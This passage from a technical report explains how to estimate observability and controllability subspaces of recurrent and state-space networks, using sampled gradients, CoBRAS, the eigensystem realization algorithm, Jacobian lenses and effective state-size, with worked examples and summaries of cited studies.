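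In the three-direction example, the snapshots are (1, 0, 1) at the output step, (0.9, 0, 0.8) one step earlier, (0.81, 0, 0.64) two steps earlier, and so on. The middle entry is always zero, so we can tell without perturbing h₂ that it doesn't affect the output. The outer products of these vectors sum to W_o, whose nonzero entries are 5.26 for h₁, 2.78 for h₃ and 3.57 for their cross term. One backward pass is enough here because the example has a single output and constant Jacobians, so a gradient depends only on how many steps separate the state from the output.

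### From gradients to the observability Gramian

When the Jacobians change along the run, W_o at a chosen moment τ is the sum of ggᵀ over every output channel at every step of the horizon. A language model with 50,000 word scores and a horizon of 100 steps would need five million gradients. Random combinations of outputs avoid this. Suppose there are only two outputs, whose gradients at τ are a and b. Give each output a random sign and backpropagate their sum. The outer product of the resulting gradient is

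aaᵀ + bbᵀ ± (abᵀ + baᵀ)

The last term is positive as often as negative, so averaging over many draws leaves aaᵀ + bbᵀ, which is W_o. The same argument works in general. Let O be the matrix that maps a nudge at τ to all the outputs within the horizon, so that W_o = OᵀO. With random weights ξ on those outputs, backpropagation gives g = Oᵀξ. If ξ has mean zero and identity covariance, the average of ggᵀ is Oᵀ I O = W_o.

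Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, explain why finding the observability subspace takes far fewer gradients than perturbations. For a linear map with r directions that affect the output, every gradient lies in the observability subspace, and r random gradients almost surely span it. A perturbation only shows the response to the direction the experimenter chose. If the state has 1,000 entries and ten directions affect the output, ten random gradients are enough to determine the subspace, but after 990 random perturbations, the subspaces that fit the data can still differ from one another as much as any two ten-dimensional subspaces can.

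Gramians of trained networks are seldom exactly low-rank, but the argument still holds if their eigenvalues fall off quickly. The number of gradients needed then depends on the effective rank (the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest), not on n. In the three-direction example, W_o has eigenvalues of 7.80, 0.24 and 0, so its effective rank is 1.03. The bound on the error is relative to the largest eigenvalue, so sampling noise can still hide a weak direction, such as the one with eigenvalue 0.24.

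### A procedure with vector-Jacobian products

Libraries such as PyTorch and JAX can multiply by a Jacobian J without forming it. They compute the vector-Jacobian product ξᵀJ with a backward pass and the Jacobian-vector product Jv with a forward pass. Estimating W_o requires the vector-Jacobian product.

1. Run the network on the chosen input sequence, and store the inputs and the full state at τ.
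2. Restart from the stored state, mark it as a variable to differentiate, and run for T steps with the stored inputs.
3. Draw a random sign for each output channel at each of these steps, multiply the outputs by the signs and add everything up.
4. Backpropagate this sum to the full state at τ. For an LSTM, that means both the hidden state and the cell state.
5. Repeat from step 3 with new signs. Put the s gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix Y and divide it by √s.

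The estimate is Ŵ_o = YYᵀ, but experimenters rarely need to compute it, because the column space of Y is already the estimated observability subspace. Training code often cuts the gradient between chunks of a long text or clips large gradients. Either can spoil the result without warning, so the experimenter has to switch both off. A simple test is to perturb the state by a small amount c along a random direction v and check that the change in the signed sum of outputs, divided by c, matches gᵀv.

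Otto and colleagues estimate the average Gramian over a whole run instead of the Gramian at one moment, which lets them use more of each backward pass. They draw one output step at random and backpropagate from it alone. Each gradient within the horizon is a sample for the state at its own time step. Each pass covers only one of the L+1 output steps in the horizon, so they multiply the variance of the random weights by L+1.

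A pair of opposite kicks gives a Jacobian-vector product in the limit as their size shrinks to zero. Jacobian-vector products are better for scoring a direction v chosen in advance, since one forward pass gives vᵀW_o v with no sampling error. They also suit a network with a small state and many outputs, where one forward pass per state entry gives W_o exactly. Forward passes don't need to store intermediate activations. They are the natural choice for estimating W_c, where the experimenter perturbs all the inputs of the T steps before τ at random, pushes the perturbation forward to τ, and averages the outer products of the results. The cross terms cancel as before, so the average is W_c.

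### From balanced proper orthogonal decomposition to CoBRAS

Fluid dynamics used adjoint snapshots for this purpose first. Rowley introduced balanced proper orthogonal decomposition in 2005, for linear models with far too many states to form a Gramian. The method collects the states that follow input pulses as the columns of a matrix X, and the states of the adjoint system after pulses at the outputs as the columns of Y. With suitable scaling, XXᵀ is W_c and YYᵀ is W_o. It then takes the singular value decomposition of their product, which finds matched pairs of directions and the gain between each pair:

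YᵀX = UΣVᵀ

The gains on the diagonal of Σ are the Hankel singular values, because their squares are the nonzero eigenvalues of W_c W_o. The matrix YᵀX has one row for each gradient and one column for each state, so its size does not depend on n.

The decomposition also gives two sets of directions. The columns of Ψ = YUΣ^(−1/2) are used to compute the reduced coordinates from the state, z = Ψᵀh, and the columns of Φ = XVΣ^(−1/2) are used to convert them back to an approximate state, Φz. In the three-direction example, the direction in Ψ is (1, 0, 0.68) and the direction in Φ is (1, 0.35, 0). They differ because h₃ affects the output but is not driven by the input, while h₂ is driven by the input but does not affect the output. Using both directions gives the correct one-unit system, in which the unit keeps 0.9 of its value at each step.

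Balanced proper orthogonal decomposition assumes linear dynamics. Otto and colleagues extended it to nonlinear systems with covariance balancing reduction using adjoint snapshots (CoBRAS). States collected along ordinary runs replace the impulse responses in X, so XXᵀ becomes the state covariance. Gradients sampled along the same runs go into Y, so YYᵀ becomes the gradient covariance, an average of W_o over the run. These two matrices transform exactly as W_c and W_o do under a change of coordinates, so the singular values still don't depend on the units of the hidden state.

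The method also has an error bound, which assumes that the states follow a Gaussian distribution for any given input sequence. If r coordinates are kept, the mean squared error in the predicted outputs is at most a constant times the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. The constant is one if states and inputs are jointly Gaussian. The hidden states of trained networks are generally not Gaussian, so for them the bound is only a guide. The bound also applies to the best possible function of the r coordinates, which still has to be found.

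Anyone who wants the observability subspace itself should use Y alone. Multiplying by X also weights directions by how much the state varies along them on ordinary data, so CoBRAS discards a direction that affects the output if the data never excites it, just as balanced truncation discards h₃.

### What CoBRAS found in fluids and oscillators

Otto and colleagues first tried CoBRAS on a system with three states and one output, the sum of the three. The third state is small and decays quickly, so methods that keep the directions of largest variance tend to discard it, but while it lasts it multiplies the growth of the other two. From two recorded runs, CoBRAS found a two-dimensional model that predicted 100 new runs about as accurately as a projection tuned by gradient descent to minimise the error. Any horizon of four or more sampling intervals worked about equally well.

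The second test was a simulated jet of fluid with 100,000 states, in which small disturbances near the nozzle grow as they move downstream. Otto and colleagues reduced it to 40 coordinates with several methods. Proper orthogonal decomposition reproduced the recorded states best at nearly all times, but the model built on it failed to predict the disturbance's growth. The model from balanced proper orthogonal decomposition captured the early growth, then diverged as nonlinear effects became important. The CoBRAS model captured the early growth and stayed physically plausible, but its later predictions were inaccurate, and for some numbers of coordinates it diverged on the larger disturbances. So the directions that explain most of a state's variance can be the wrong ones for predicting how it will change, though better directions do not guarantee a good model.

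In *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections*, Zolman, Mokbel and colleagues (2026) replaced hand-written adjoint code with ordinary backpropagation through simulators written in JAX. For each system, they chose as the output one quantity that jumps during a rare event, and took gradients of its future values.

In a turbulent two-dimensional flow with 65,536 states and occasional bursts of energy dissipation, a classifier using two CoBRAS coordinates predicted the bursts as well as one using at least eight coordinates from proper orthogonal decomposition. In a network of 101 coupled oscillators that occasionally all fire together, the reading directions had a sharp cusp near oscillator 23. Earlier work had found that these events become much more likely once 23 oscillators are active. For rogue waves in a model of the deep ocean,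 a version of the method that slides along the wave correctly identified 92.7% of events in held-out data and correctly ruled out 97.7% of the other cases.

Zolman and colleagues then used the leading directions to control each system. They steered the turbulent flow towards its ordinary range throughout the run, but pushed the oscillators and the waves only when a classifier predicted an extreme event. No extreme event occurred in the controlled runs they show. This is good evidence that control along these directions can stop an event, but weaker evidence that events normally start along them, because a push strong enough to stop an event need not act on its cause.

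Their last experiment is the closest to the case of a recurrent network. They replaced the simulator with a neural network trained to predict the turbulent flow one time unit ahead, and backpropagated through repeated applications of that network. The first two directions were nearly identical to those from the simulator.

### Averaging Jacobians and averaging their squares

Squaring the gains before averaging them prevents positive and negative gains from canceling. Suppose increasing a hidden unit's activation by 1 raises a word's score by 1 in one context and lowers it by 1 in another, as might happen with a unit for praise before and after the word "not". The two gains average to zero, but their squares average to 1. A Gramian uses the average of the squares, so it correctly shows that the unit is visible in the output.

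For matrices, with J̄ as the mean Jacobian over contexts,

mean of JᵀJ = J̄ᵀJ̄ + mean of (J − J̄)ᵀ(J − J̄)

Both terms on the right are nonnegative for every direction, so any direction that affects the output through the mean Jacobian also has a positive score in the averaged Gramian. A direction whose gains cancel on average has a positive score too, even though it has no effect through the mean Jacobian. Averaging the gradients before taking the outer product loses the second term. The error is worse with random output signs, because the average gradient then tends to zero for every direction.

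Jacobians are sometimes averaged in order to cancel effects specific to individual inputs. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to find what a language model is disposed to say. Their models are transformers, which have no recurrent state. Instead, each position in the text has a vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads and updates. The lens is the mean Jacobian, over a thousand prompts, from the residual stream at one layer to the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues average to isolate the model's general disposition to voice a concept, which a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes with how the concept is used in that prompt.

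Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what survives the averaging. For a unit direction v they write

‖J̄v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

where a is the average size of the response. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The first, ρ_τ, measures how far the responses at different later positions point the same way, and ρ_c measures the same thing across contexts. In the example with gains of 1 and −1, a is 1 and ρ_c is 0. The Gramian has no such factors. If it averages over the same positions and contexts, its score for v is at least a², however inconsistent the responses are.

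Ostrow and colleagues also built a prediction task very close to this example. A visible key tells the model whether to flip the next observation. If flips happen half the time, ρ_c is zero for the ideal predictor. In the two-layer transformers they trained on the task, ρ_c was much higher, so the cancellation was only partial. They suggest that transformers may be biased towards information that doesn't depend on context.

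### The Jacobian lens for a recurrent state

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the lens to Mamba models. These are language models in which each layer has a recurrent state. The update is linear in that state, but its coefficients depend on the current input. Let r(t) be the part of the gradient that reaches the state h(t) of one layer through what the layer reads out at step t. The whole gradient then obeys

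g(t) = r(t) + A(t)ᵀ g(t+1)

This is the same adjoint recursion, but each step adds a new term because the target now sums over many positions. Within the layer, the recursion needs no small-change approximation because A(t) depends on the layer's input, not its state.

Wang and Reid average g(t) to get a full-path lens and r(t) to get a readout-only lens. For h₁ in the three-direction example, the readout-only value is 1 and the full-path value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The two lenses differ most for information that the layer stores now and reads later. For example, a direction that the layer does not read at this step but reads once a question arrives can have an r(t) of zero and a large g(t). Therefore, only the full-path lens matches the definition of observability for the state of a recurrent layer. The readout-only lens still includes some effects on later positions, because later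 layers can carry forward what this layer has just read out.

Both state lenses are mean Jacobians, so they can miss directions whose effect changes sign. Wang and Reid's measurements suggest this loss can be serious, although they come from Mamba-2's residual stream, not its recurrent state. They computed Jacobians to the final layer at 200 positions in different texts, following only the effect on the same position. The average cosine similarity between Jacobians from different texts was 0.03 at the first layer, 0.16 halfway through and 0.54 near the end. If all the Jacobians at the first layer were equally large, their mean would keep only about 3% of their squared size. The full-path lens still carries useful information, and it recovered known intermediate concepts from Mamba-2 better than the residual-stream lens did.

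The same recursion would give a Gramian if the experimenter took the outer product of each g(t) before averaging. Wang and Reid's code would need to change, however, because it saves memory by summing the gradients from all positions without computing each one individually. That sum is enough to compute the average gradient but not the average outer product.

### Gramians from the Jacobians of feedforward networks

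Two recent papers build Gramians from the Jacobians of trained non-recurrent networks. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) stacks the activations of all hidden layers into one state and computes W_c and W_o from the Jacobians at a single input. When activations saturate, the inputs have less control over the hidden units, the largest Hankel singular value shrinks, and the dominant direction moves to other units.

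The set-up is flawed because it counts only each unit's direct effect on the output. Units before the last hidden layer affect the output only through later layers, so W_o scores them all at zero. In the paper's first example, the unit that responds most strongly to the input is in the first hidden layer, so its observability score is zero by construction. Backpropagating from the output to every layer would correct this. That example also has only one input and one output, so it could have shown only one dominant direction.

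*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) differentiates the output with respect to every layer. Its balanced test, which works much like CoBRAS, estimates how many dimensions are useful in each layer. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the test reduced the total width of the hidden layers from 1,024 to 277, and accuracy fell from 96.60% to 95.45%. For a classifier of small colour photographs, the width fell from 4,608 to 1,339 and accuracy hardly changed, from 54.45% to 54.44%. The reduced networks were new networks trained with the smaller widths, so their accuracy shows that those widths were sufficient but provides little evidence about whether the test found the right directions in the original networks.

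Backpropagating to hidden activations and balancing the result against their covariance both carry over directly to recurrent networks, but setting A to zero does not. It works for a feedforward layer because the layer holds its activations only once for each input. A recurrent state affects the output at the current step and, through A, at every later step, so its Gramian has to sum these effects over a stated horizon.

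### Where gradients mislead

A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, so it can be tiny even when a larger change would open a gate and alter the output. Suppose a GRU's hidden unit feeds a sigmoid gate with a weight of 10, and the gate controls whether a value of 1 reaches the output. If the unit is at −1, the gate is almost shut and the gradient of the output is about 0.00045. Raising the unit to 1 opens the gate and changes the output by 0.9999, whereas a linear estimate from the gradient gives a change of only 0.0009. The unit's score in W_o is about 0.0000002 when computed from the gradient, and more than a million times larger, 0.25, when computed from a kick of size 2.

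The gradient is accurate for small changes, and while the gate is shut, the unit is nearly unobservable by the local definition. A larger edit along it could still affect the output. Sampling gradients over many runs helps if the gate is at least partly open in some of them. If the gate is shut throughout the data, only finite perturbations will reveal the unit's effect.

Long horizons cause a different problem, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a Jacobian at every step. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, a factor of about 0.00003 remains after 100 steps, and the Gramian squares that. The small score correctly reflects the faded influence, but low-precision arithmetic may round it to zero. If each step multiplies the gradient by 1.1, it grows nearly 14,000-fold over 100 steps, and the linear prediction fails for all but the tiniest nudges. For a nudge of 0.001, the predicted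 change in a later hidden unit is about 14, but a GRU unit that stays between −1 and 1 can't change by more than 2.

In a chaotic system, repeated multiplication also turns nearly all gradients towards the fastest-growing direction, so Y appears to have rank one regardless of what the network does over shorter spans. Zolman and colleagues found that their results for the turbulent flow depended on the horizon, which they attribute to chaos. One wave pattern was the leading direction with a horizon of one time unit, third or fourth with four units, and absent from the first six with eight. The first four directions together predicted bursts about equally well at every horizon, so the subspace was more useful than the ranking within it. For a recurrent network, it is safest to compute the Gramian at several horizons and check its leading directions with finite kicks.

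## How are impulse responses turned into subspaces?

The estimates described so far require recording the hidden state, perturbing it or taking gradients with respect to it. An older method needs only the impulse response, the sequence of outputs that follows a brief pulse at the input. It works because past inputs can affect future outputs only through the present hidden state. If only three directions of that state connect inputs to outputs, a matrix of responses from past inputs to future outputs has rank three, however many inputs and outputs there are.

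### The Hankel matrix and its two factors

With constant Jacobians, a unit pulse produces the outputs CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. These are the Markov parameters, and each is a matrix with a row for every output channel and a column for every input channel. The Hankel matrix H arranges them by the time between input and output:

| | Input 1 step ago | Input 2 steps ago | Input 3 steps ago |
|---|---|---|---|
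| Output now | CB | CAB | CA²B |
| Output 1 step later | CAB | CA²B | CA³B |
| Output 2 steps later | CA²B | CA³B | CA⁴B |

Each entry is the product of a factor that depends only on its row (C, CA or CA²) and one that depends only on its column (B, AB or A²B). The whole matrix therefore factorises as

H = OK

where O stacks C, CA, CA² and so on, and K puts B, AB, A²B and so on side by side. K converts past inputs into the present hidden state, and O converts that state into future outputs. The Gramians and subspaces of the earlier sections follow from these two factors, since W_c = KKᵀ and W_o = OᵀO.

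If H has enough rows and columns, its rank is the dimension of the part of the state that is both controllable and observable. The singular values of H are the Hankel singular values, because HHᵀ = O W_c Oᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as W_c W_o.

### The eigensystem realization algorithm

A realization is a set of matrices A, B and C that reproduces a given impulse response. Ho and Kalman showed in 1966 how to construct one from a Hankel matrix. Their procedure works on noise-free data, according to *Mathematical Correlation of Modal Parameter Identification Methods via System Realization Theory* (Juang, 1986). To handle test data, Juang and Pappa added a singular value decomposition in *An Eigensystem Realization Algorithm for Modal Parameter Identification and Model Reduction* (1985). They first used the algorithm to analyse the vibration of aerospace structures (Murshed, Chowdhury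 and colleagues, 2020, *Towards an improved Eigensystem Realization Algorithm for low-error guarantees*).

1. Send a brief pulse into each input channel in turn and record every output at each later step.
2. Build H from these responses, and build a shifted copy H′ that starts one step later, with CAB in its first position.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition H = UΣVᵀ.
4. Keep the r largest singular values, Σ_r, and the matching columns U_r and V_r.
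5. Compute A_r = Σ_r^(−1/2) U_rᵀ H′ V_r Σ_r^(−1/2). Take B_r from the first columns of Σ_r^(1/2) V_rᵀ, one for each input channel, and C_r from the first rows of U_r Σ_r^(1/2), one for each output channel.

The last step works because U_r Σ_r^(1/2) and Σ_r^(1/2) V_rᵀ are a valid choice of O and K. The top block of O is C, and the first block of K is B. The shifted matrix is H′ = OAK, so removing O from the left and K from the right leaves A. Splitting Σ_r evenly between the two factors also makes both Gramians of the new model equal Σ_r, so the model is balanced.

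In some networks, the current input also reaches the output without passing through the hidden state. *Data-Driven Model Order Reduction with pyMOR* (Kleikamp, Mlinarić and colleagues, 2026) puts this immediate response in a separate matrix D. It has to stay out of H because it contains no information about what the hidden state carries forward.

With exact data, the singular values beyond the true rank are zero. Juang warns that noise, nonlinearity and rounding usually give H full rank, so choosing r requires a judgement about error, which a later section covers. The algorithm doesn't need every row and column of H. Juang notes that an experimenter can delete the rows from a faulty sensor, as long as the first block stays intact.

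A long memory makes H large, because H has to cover the whole response. Ma, Ahuja and Rowley (2018), in *Reduced order models for control of fluids using the Eigensystem Realization Algorithm*, sample the response every P steps and also keep the step after each sample, which they need for H′. The sampling can affect the size of the model. For a simulated storm track with 598 states, Murshed and colleagues settled on about 55 dimensions with 500 or 750 time samples, but 30 with 300 samples.

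### The three-direction example, worked twice

In the three-direction example, a pulse at the input produces the outputs 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656 and so on. The first three rows and columns of H are

(1, 0.9, 0.81), (0.9, 0.81, 0.729), (0.81, 0.729, 0.656)

Every row is 0.9 times the one above it, so the rank is one. The only nonzero singular value is 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 = 2.47, which rises toward 5.26 as the matrix grows. H′ is 0.9H, so the algorithm gives A_r = 0.9, B_r = 1 and C_r = 1. This is the correct one-unit system, but it omits h₂ and h₃.

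Now suppose the experimenter kicks each entry of the hidden state by one and records the output. After k steps, the three responses are 0.9ᵏ for h₁, zero for h₂ and 0.8ᵏ for h₃. Putting them side by side gives the row (0.9ᵏ, 0, 0.8ᵏ), and stacking the rows gives

(1, 0, 1), (0.9, 0, 0.8), (0.81, 0, 0.64)

Perturbing the state directly is equivalent to replacing B with the identity matrix, so these rows make up O. They are the adjoint snapshots from the previous section, obtained without backpropagation. O has rank two, and its rows span the plane of h₁ and h₃. Over a long horizon, its singular values approach 2.79 and 0.49, whose squares, 7.80 and 0.24, are the nonzero eigenvalues of W_o.

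The singular vectors mix the two units. Over a long horizon, the leading one is (0.82, 0, 0.58) and the other is (0.58, 0, −0.82). To separate the units, the experimenter can apply the final step of the algorithm to O and its shifted copy. The resulting A_r has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, and its eigenvectors, converted back to hidden-state coordinates, point along h₁ and h₃. This works only if the units decay at different rates. If both kept 0.9 of their value per step, the output would depend only on their sum.

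A third experiment pulses the input and records the whole hidden state, which amounts to replacing C with the identity matrix.

| Perturb | Record | Matrix obtained | Rank | Subspace found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Output | OK | 1 | None in hidden-state coordinates |
| Hidden state | Output | O | 2 | Plane of h₁ and h₃ (observability) |
| Input | Hidden state | K | 2 | Plane of h₁ and h₂ (controllability) |

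For someone who wants to edit a trained network, the last two experiments are the useful ones, because the input-output experiment misses h₃.

### Getting back to the network's coordinates

The impulse response doesn't determine which hidden units the recovered coordinates correspond to. Juang shows why by substituting h = Tz, where T is any invertible matrix. The matrices T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B and CT then produce the same outputs as A, B and C for every input. The eigenvalues of A and the Hankel singular values don't depend on T, so an experimenter can compare them between networks, but comparing individual coordinates requires more information.

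If the experimenter saves the hidden state after each input pulse, the saved states and the singular value decomposition of H give Φ, the set of directions from the previous section that converts recovered coordinates back into a hidden state. Computing a coordinate from a given hidden state requires the other set, Ψ, which depends on the rows of O. Those rows can come from direct kicks or from backpropagation.

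Φ and Ψ match those of balanced proper orthogonal decomposition, which Ma, Ahuja and Rowley proved equivalent to the eigensystem realization algorithm. The Hankel matrix that the algorithm assembles from outputs equals YᵀX, the product of adjoint snapshots and recorded states, so both methods produce the same matrices A_r, B_r and C_r, apart from numerical error.

Because of this equivalence, an experimenter can get a balanced model from a physical system, where adjoint simulation is impossible. The algorithm also forms H with about 1% of the computation that balanced proper orthogonal decomposition needs, according to Ma and colleagues. With 201 block rows and 201 block columns, balanced proper orthogonal decomposition computes 40,401 block products, whereas the algorithm needs only 401 distinct Markov parameters and copies them into place.

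They also cite a channel flow in which a model built on the directions of largest variance failed to reproduce the growth of disturbances, as in the jet described earlier. Five such directions captured over 99.7% of the energy in the data, but the model needed 17 to match a balanced model with three coordinates.

The algorithm can't provide Ψ without adjoint data or state kicks. Ma and colleagues tried approximating it by Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, which requires only recorded states, but the resulting models were not balanced and performed worse. In the three-direction example, the approximation gives (0.89, 0.31, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0.68), so it puts weight on h₂, which never affects the output, and none on h₃. Projecting the system with it gives a one-unit model whose impulse response is 1.20, 1.03, 0.88 and so on, instead of 1, 0.9, 0.81. Backpropagation makes this approximation unnecessary for trained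 networks.

### Many inputs and outputs

H has a block of rows for each time lag, with one row per output channel, so it can become very large. For a language model with a 1,024-entry embedding as input and 50,000 word scores as outputs, using 100 lags along both the rows and the columns gives H about 512 billion entries.

Tangential projection reduces the number of input and output channels before H is built. *Data-driven Balanced Truncation for Predictive Model Order Reduction of Aeroacoustic Response* (2023) describes using two singular value decompositions of the Markov parameters. The first, with all the parameters placed side by side, gives the output combinations that respond most strongly. The second, with them stacked vertically, gives the input combinations that produce the strongest responses. Keeping 20 of each in the language-model example would cut H to 2,000 by 2,000, or four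 million entries. Kleikamp and colleagues include this option in pyMOR, a free Python library.

The reduced model maps 20 input combinations to 20 output combinations, so the experimenter has to convert its inputs and outputs back to the original channels. The projection can also discard a weak but important output. With exact data, any observability directions found from the reduced model are real, because they affect some combination of the original outputs. Other directions may be missing.

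### Distilling Hyena's filters

No published study appears to have applied the eigensystem realization algorithm to the hidden-state responses of a trained LSTM or GRU. The use of Hankel matrices is better documented for convolutional language models. Each layer of Hyena, a 2023 design, contains long filters that compute weighted sums of past values. These filters are already impulse responses, so measuring them requires no perturbation.

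Generating text with long filters is slow because every new token requires another sum over the past, whereas a recurrence only updates a fixed-size state. Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2023), in *Laughing Hyena Distillery*, therefore converted each trained filter into a small linear recurrence. They used Ho and Kalman's theorem that the smallest state that reproduces a filter exactly has as many dimensions as the rank of the filter's infinite Hankel matrix. With a smaller state, the largest singular value of the difference between the filter's and the recurrence's Hankel matrices is at least as large as the largest discarded singular value.

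Massaroli and colleagues used the singular values only to choose the size of the state. They then fitted the recurrence by gradient descent, writing each filter as a sum of terms that decay or oscillate. The table shows the accuracy of a model with 154 million parameters before and after distillation. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and PIQA tests how well it chooses between two answers about everyday physical tasks.

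| Model | LAMBADA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original filters | 43.2% | 64.6% |
| 16 dimensions per filter | 43.1% | 64.7% |
| 8 dimensions per filter | 0.0% | 51.5% |

The singular values had indicated that about 16 dimensions would be enough. The collapse at eight shows that discarding a few too many can severely reduce performance. The filters' effective dimension also started high and fell during training. These results are good evidence that Hankel singular values can predict a sufficient state size in a trained model. They don't test any particular subspace, since gradient descent chose the coordinates of the new state.

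### When the Jacobians change from step to step

A gated network's response to a pulse depends on when the pulse arrives, unlike that of a Hyena filter, which applies the same weights at every position. One series of Markov parameters therefore can't fill the whole matrix, and the experimenter needs a table with an entry for every pair of input step and later output step. For each step τ, a block of this table, H(τ), contains the responses of outputs from τ onwards to inputs before τ.

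This block still factorises as H(τ) = O(τ)K(τ), with products of successive Jacobians replacing the powers of A. Its entries no longer repeat along the diagonals, so each input channel needs a pulse at every step. But the same runs work for every τ, because recording the response to a pulse until the end of the run fills one column of the whole table.

The calculation of A also changes. K(τ+1) contains the effects of all the inputs in K(τ), carried forward by one step, plus a new block for the latest input. Removing that block leaves A(τ)K(τ), and multiplying by the pseudoinverse of K(τ) gives A(τ) in the recovered coordinates. The number of coordinates can change between steps. In the earlier example of a unit that a gate clears at a full stop, if the gate admits nothing new at that step, H(τ) has rank one before the full stop, zero immediately after it, and one again once the next input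 arrives.

### Effective state-size

*Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma et al., 2025) uses the rank of H(τ) to measure how much of its memory a trained layer uses. For a given input, the layer computes y = Tu, where T holds the weights from every input step to every output step. In a recurrent layer, the entry from step j to step i is C_i A_{i−1} … A_{j+1} B_j. Effective state-size is the rank of the block of T that connects past inputs to future outputs. The paper usually computes it separately for each channel and averages the results.

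For a layer with fixed coefficients, this rank equals the size of the smallest state that can produce the same outputs, but for a selective state-space model such as Mamba, it is only a lower bound. Later inputs determine whether a stored direction affects the output, and they aren't available when the state is updated, so a recurrence may have to store information that is never used. Parnichkun and colleagues therefore give the rank of K(τ) as the state size that a recurrence could achieve using past inputs alone. In this report's terms, that rank is the dimension of the controllability subspace.

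They also describe effective state-size as the smaller of the ranks of O(τ) and K(τ), but this is only an upper limit. In the three-direction example, O and K both have rank two, but their product has rank one.

T also differs from the response to a real perturbation because it holds A, B and C at the values they took on the original input. In Mamba, changing an input also changes these coefficients, and T leaves that effect out. T describes only the effect on the layer's own output, which later layers may not use.

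Parnichkun and colleagues replace the strict rank with two approximate ones. One counts the singular values above a chosen tolerance. The other divides each singular value by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of the results. The entropy version doesn't need a tolerance, but it ignores the overall size of the singular values. Eight singular values of 0.000001 each give an entropy rank of eight, although the layer has almost no memory. Counting them with a tolerance of 0.001 gives a rank of zero.

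### What effective state-size showed in trained models

Parnichkun and colleagues trained small models on a recall task, in which the model reads pairs of keys and values and later has to supply the value for a given key. They varied the number of pairs from 8 to 128 and the sequence length from 64 to 2,048 tokens. The models used one of four types of layer:

- Linear attention keeps everything it writes to its state.
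- Weighted linear attention lets the state decay at fixed, learned rates.
- Gated linear attention, like Mamba, chooses the decay rates from the input.
- Softmax attention, the standard transformer layer, can refer back to every past input.

Accuracy correlated much more strongly with effective state-size per key-value pair than with nominal state size per pair. The correlation largely disappeared when effective state-size was not divided by the number of pairs, so the measure is informative only relative to the task's demands.

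Recurrent models with only eight state entries per channel used nearly all of them and lost accuracy as the number of pairs rose. Gated and weighted linear attention failed differently with 128 pairs, leaving most of a larger state unused. Parnichkun and colleagues attribute this to decay. Even if each step keeps 99% of a value, only about 0.004% remains after 1,000 steps.

They tested this explanation by adding a training penalty that pulled A in the second of the two recurrent layers towards the identity matrix. On sequences of 4,096 tokens with 128 pairs, gated and weighted linear attention outperformed plain linear attention with the penalty but did worse without it. This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlations because it changes the suspected cause, but the penalty also makes memories last longer, so the improvement can't be attributed to a higher rank alone.

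A similar problem appeared in Mamba's recurrent layer before any training. Without the short convolution that normally precedes it, the layer failed to learn the recall task with any state size from 16 to 256. Adding state entries also did not reliably raise its effective state-size at initialisation. The entries' initial decay rates are proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the first entry keeps 61% of its value at each step, the sixteenth keeps 0.03%, so extra entries add almost no memory. In a hybrid of this layer and gated linear attention, slowing the decay raised the initial effective state-size and the final accuracy.

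The measure also predicted how well a layer would compress. Parnichkun and colleagues took gated linear attention layers with 256 state entries per channel and trained smaller layers, with 16 to 128 entries, to imitate them. At every size, the imitation was worse when the original layer had a higher effective state-size.

In language models, effective state-size changed with the text. In Falcon Mamba 7B, it dropped at special tokens that separate passages, as it would if the model were clearing its state. The drops were much smaller when ordinary full stops replaced the special tokens. Parnichkun and colleagues then trained four one-billion-parameter language models, each with a different type of layer. Softmax attention showed the clearest drops, followed by gated linear attention. Weighted linear attention showed only slight drops, and linear attention showed none. The models' ability to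 recall word pairs from earlier in the text followed a similar order. This suggests that clearing the state helps recall, but the evidence comes from only four models and a handful of invented sentences, and other differences between the layer types could also explain the ranking.

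## Can the subspaces be estimated from ordinary input and output records?

Most of the methods described so far perturb the network or differentiate it, but subspace identification needs only a record of the inputs a system happened to receive and the outputs it produced. The responses to successive inputs overlap in such a record, so regression has to separate them.

### From a record to the observability matrix

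At any moment, the next f outputs depend on the present hidden state and on the inputs that arrive afterwards. With constant Jacobians, and one column for every moment in the record,

Y_f = OX + GU_f + E

Y_f holds the next f outputs, U_f the next f inputs, X the hidden states and E the noise. O is the observability matrix, and G contains the Markov parameters that link each future input to later outputs. When X is not observed, LZ can replace it, where Z stacks the last p inputs and outputs and L is an unknown matrix that maps them to the present state. This works if p is large enough that older data add almost nothing. The product OL then maps past inputs and outputs to future outputs, as a Hankel matrix does. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (Mercère, 2013) describes how to estimate OL.

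1. Fill one column of Z, U_f and Y_f for each moment in the record.
2. Predict every row of Y_f and Z from U_f by least squares and keep only the residuals. This projects out the future inputs.
3. Regress the residuals of Y_f on those of Z. The coefficients estimate OL.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition PΣQᵀ of this estimate and keep the r largest singular values. The left factor, P_rΣ_r^(1/2), estimates O.
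5. Read C from the first rows of O. Each later block of rows equals the one above it times A, so a least-squares fit between successive blocks gives A.

In the three-direction example, a record that starts from rest with random inputs gives a matrix of rank one and A = 0.9, just as the impulse response did. If h₃ starts at a nonzero value, the rank is two and the eigenvalues of A are 0.9 and 0.8. An ordinary record can therefore reveal a direction that no input reaches, but only until the initial value decays. After 20 steps, h₃ is at about 1% of its initial value.

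### N4SID, MOESP and canonical variate analysis

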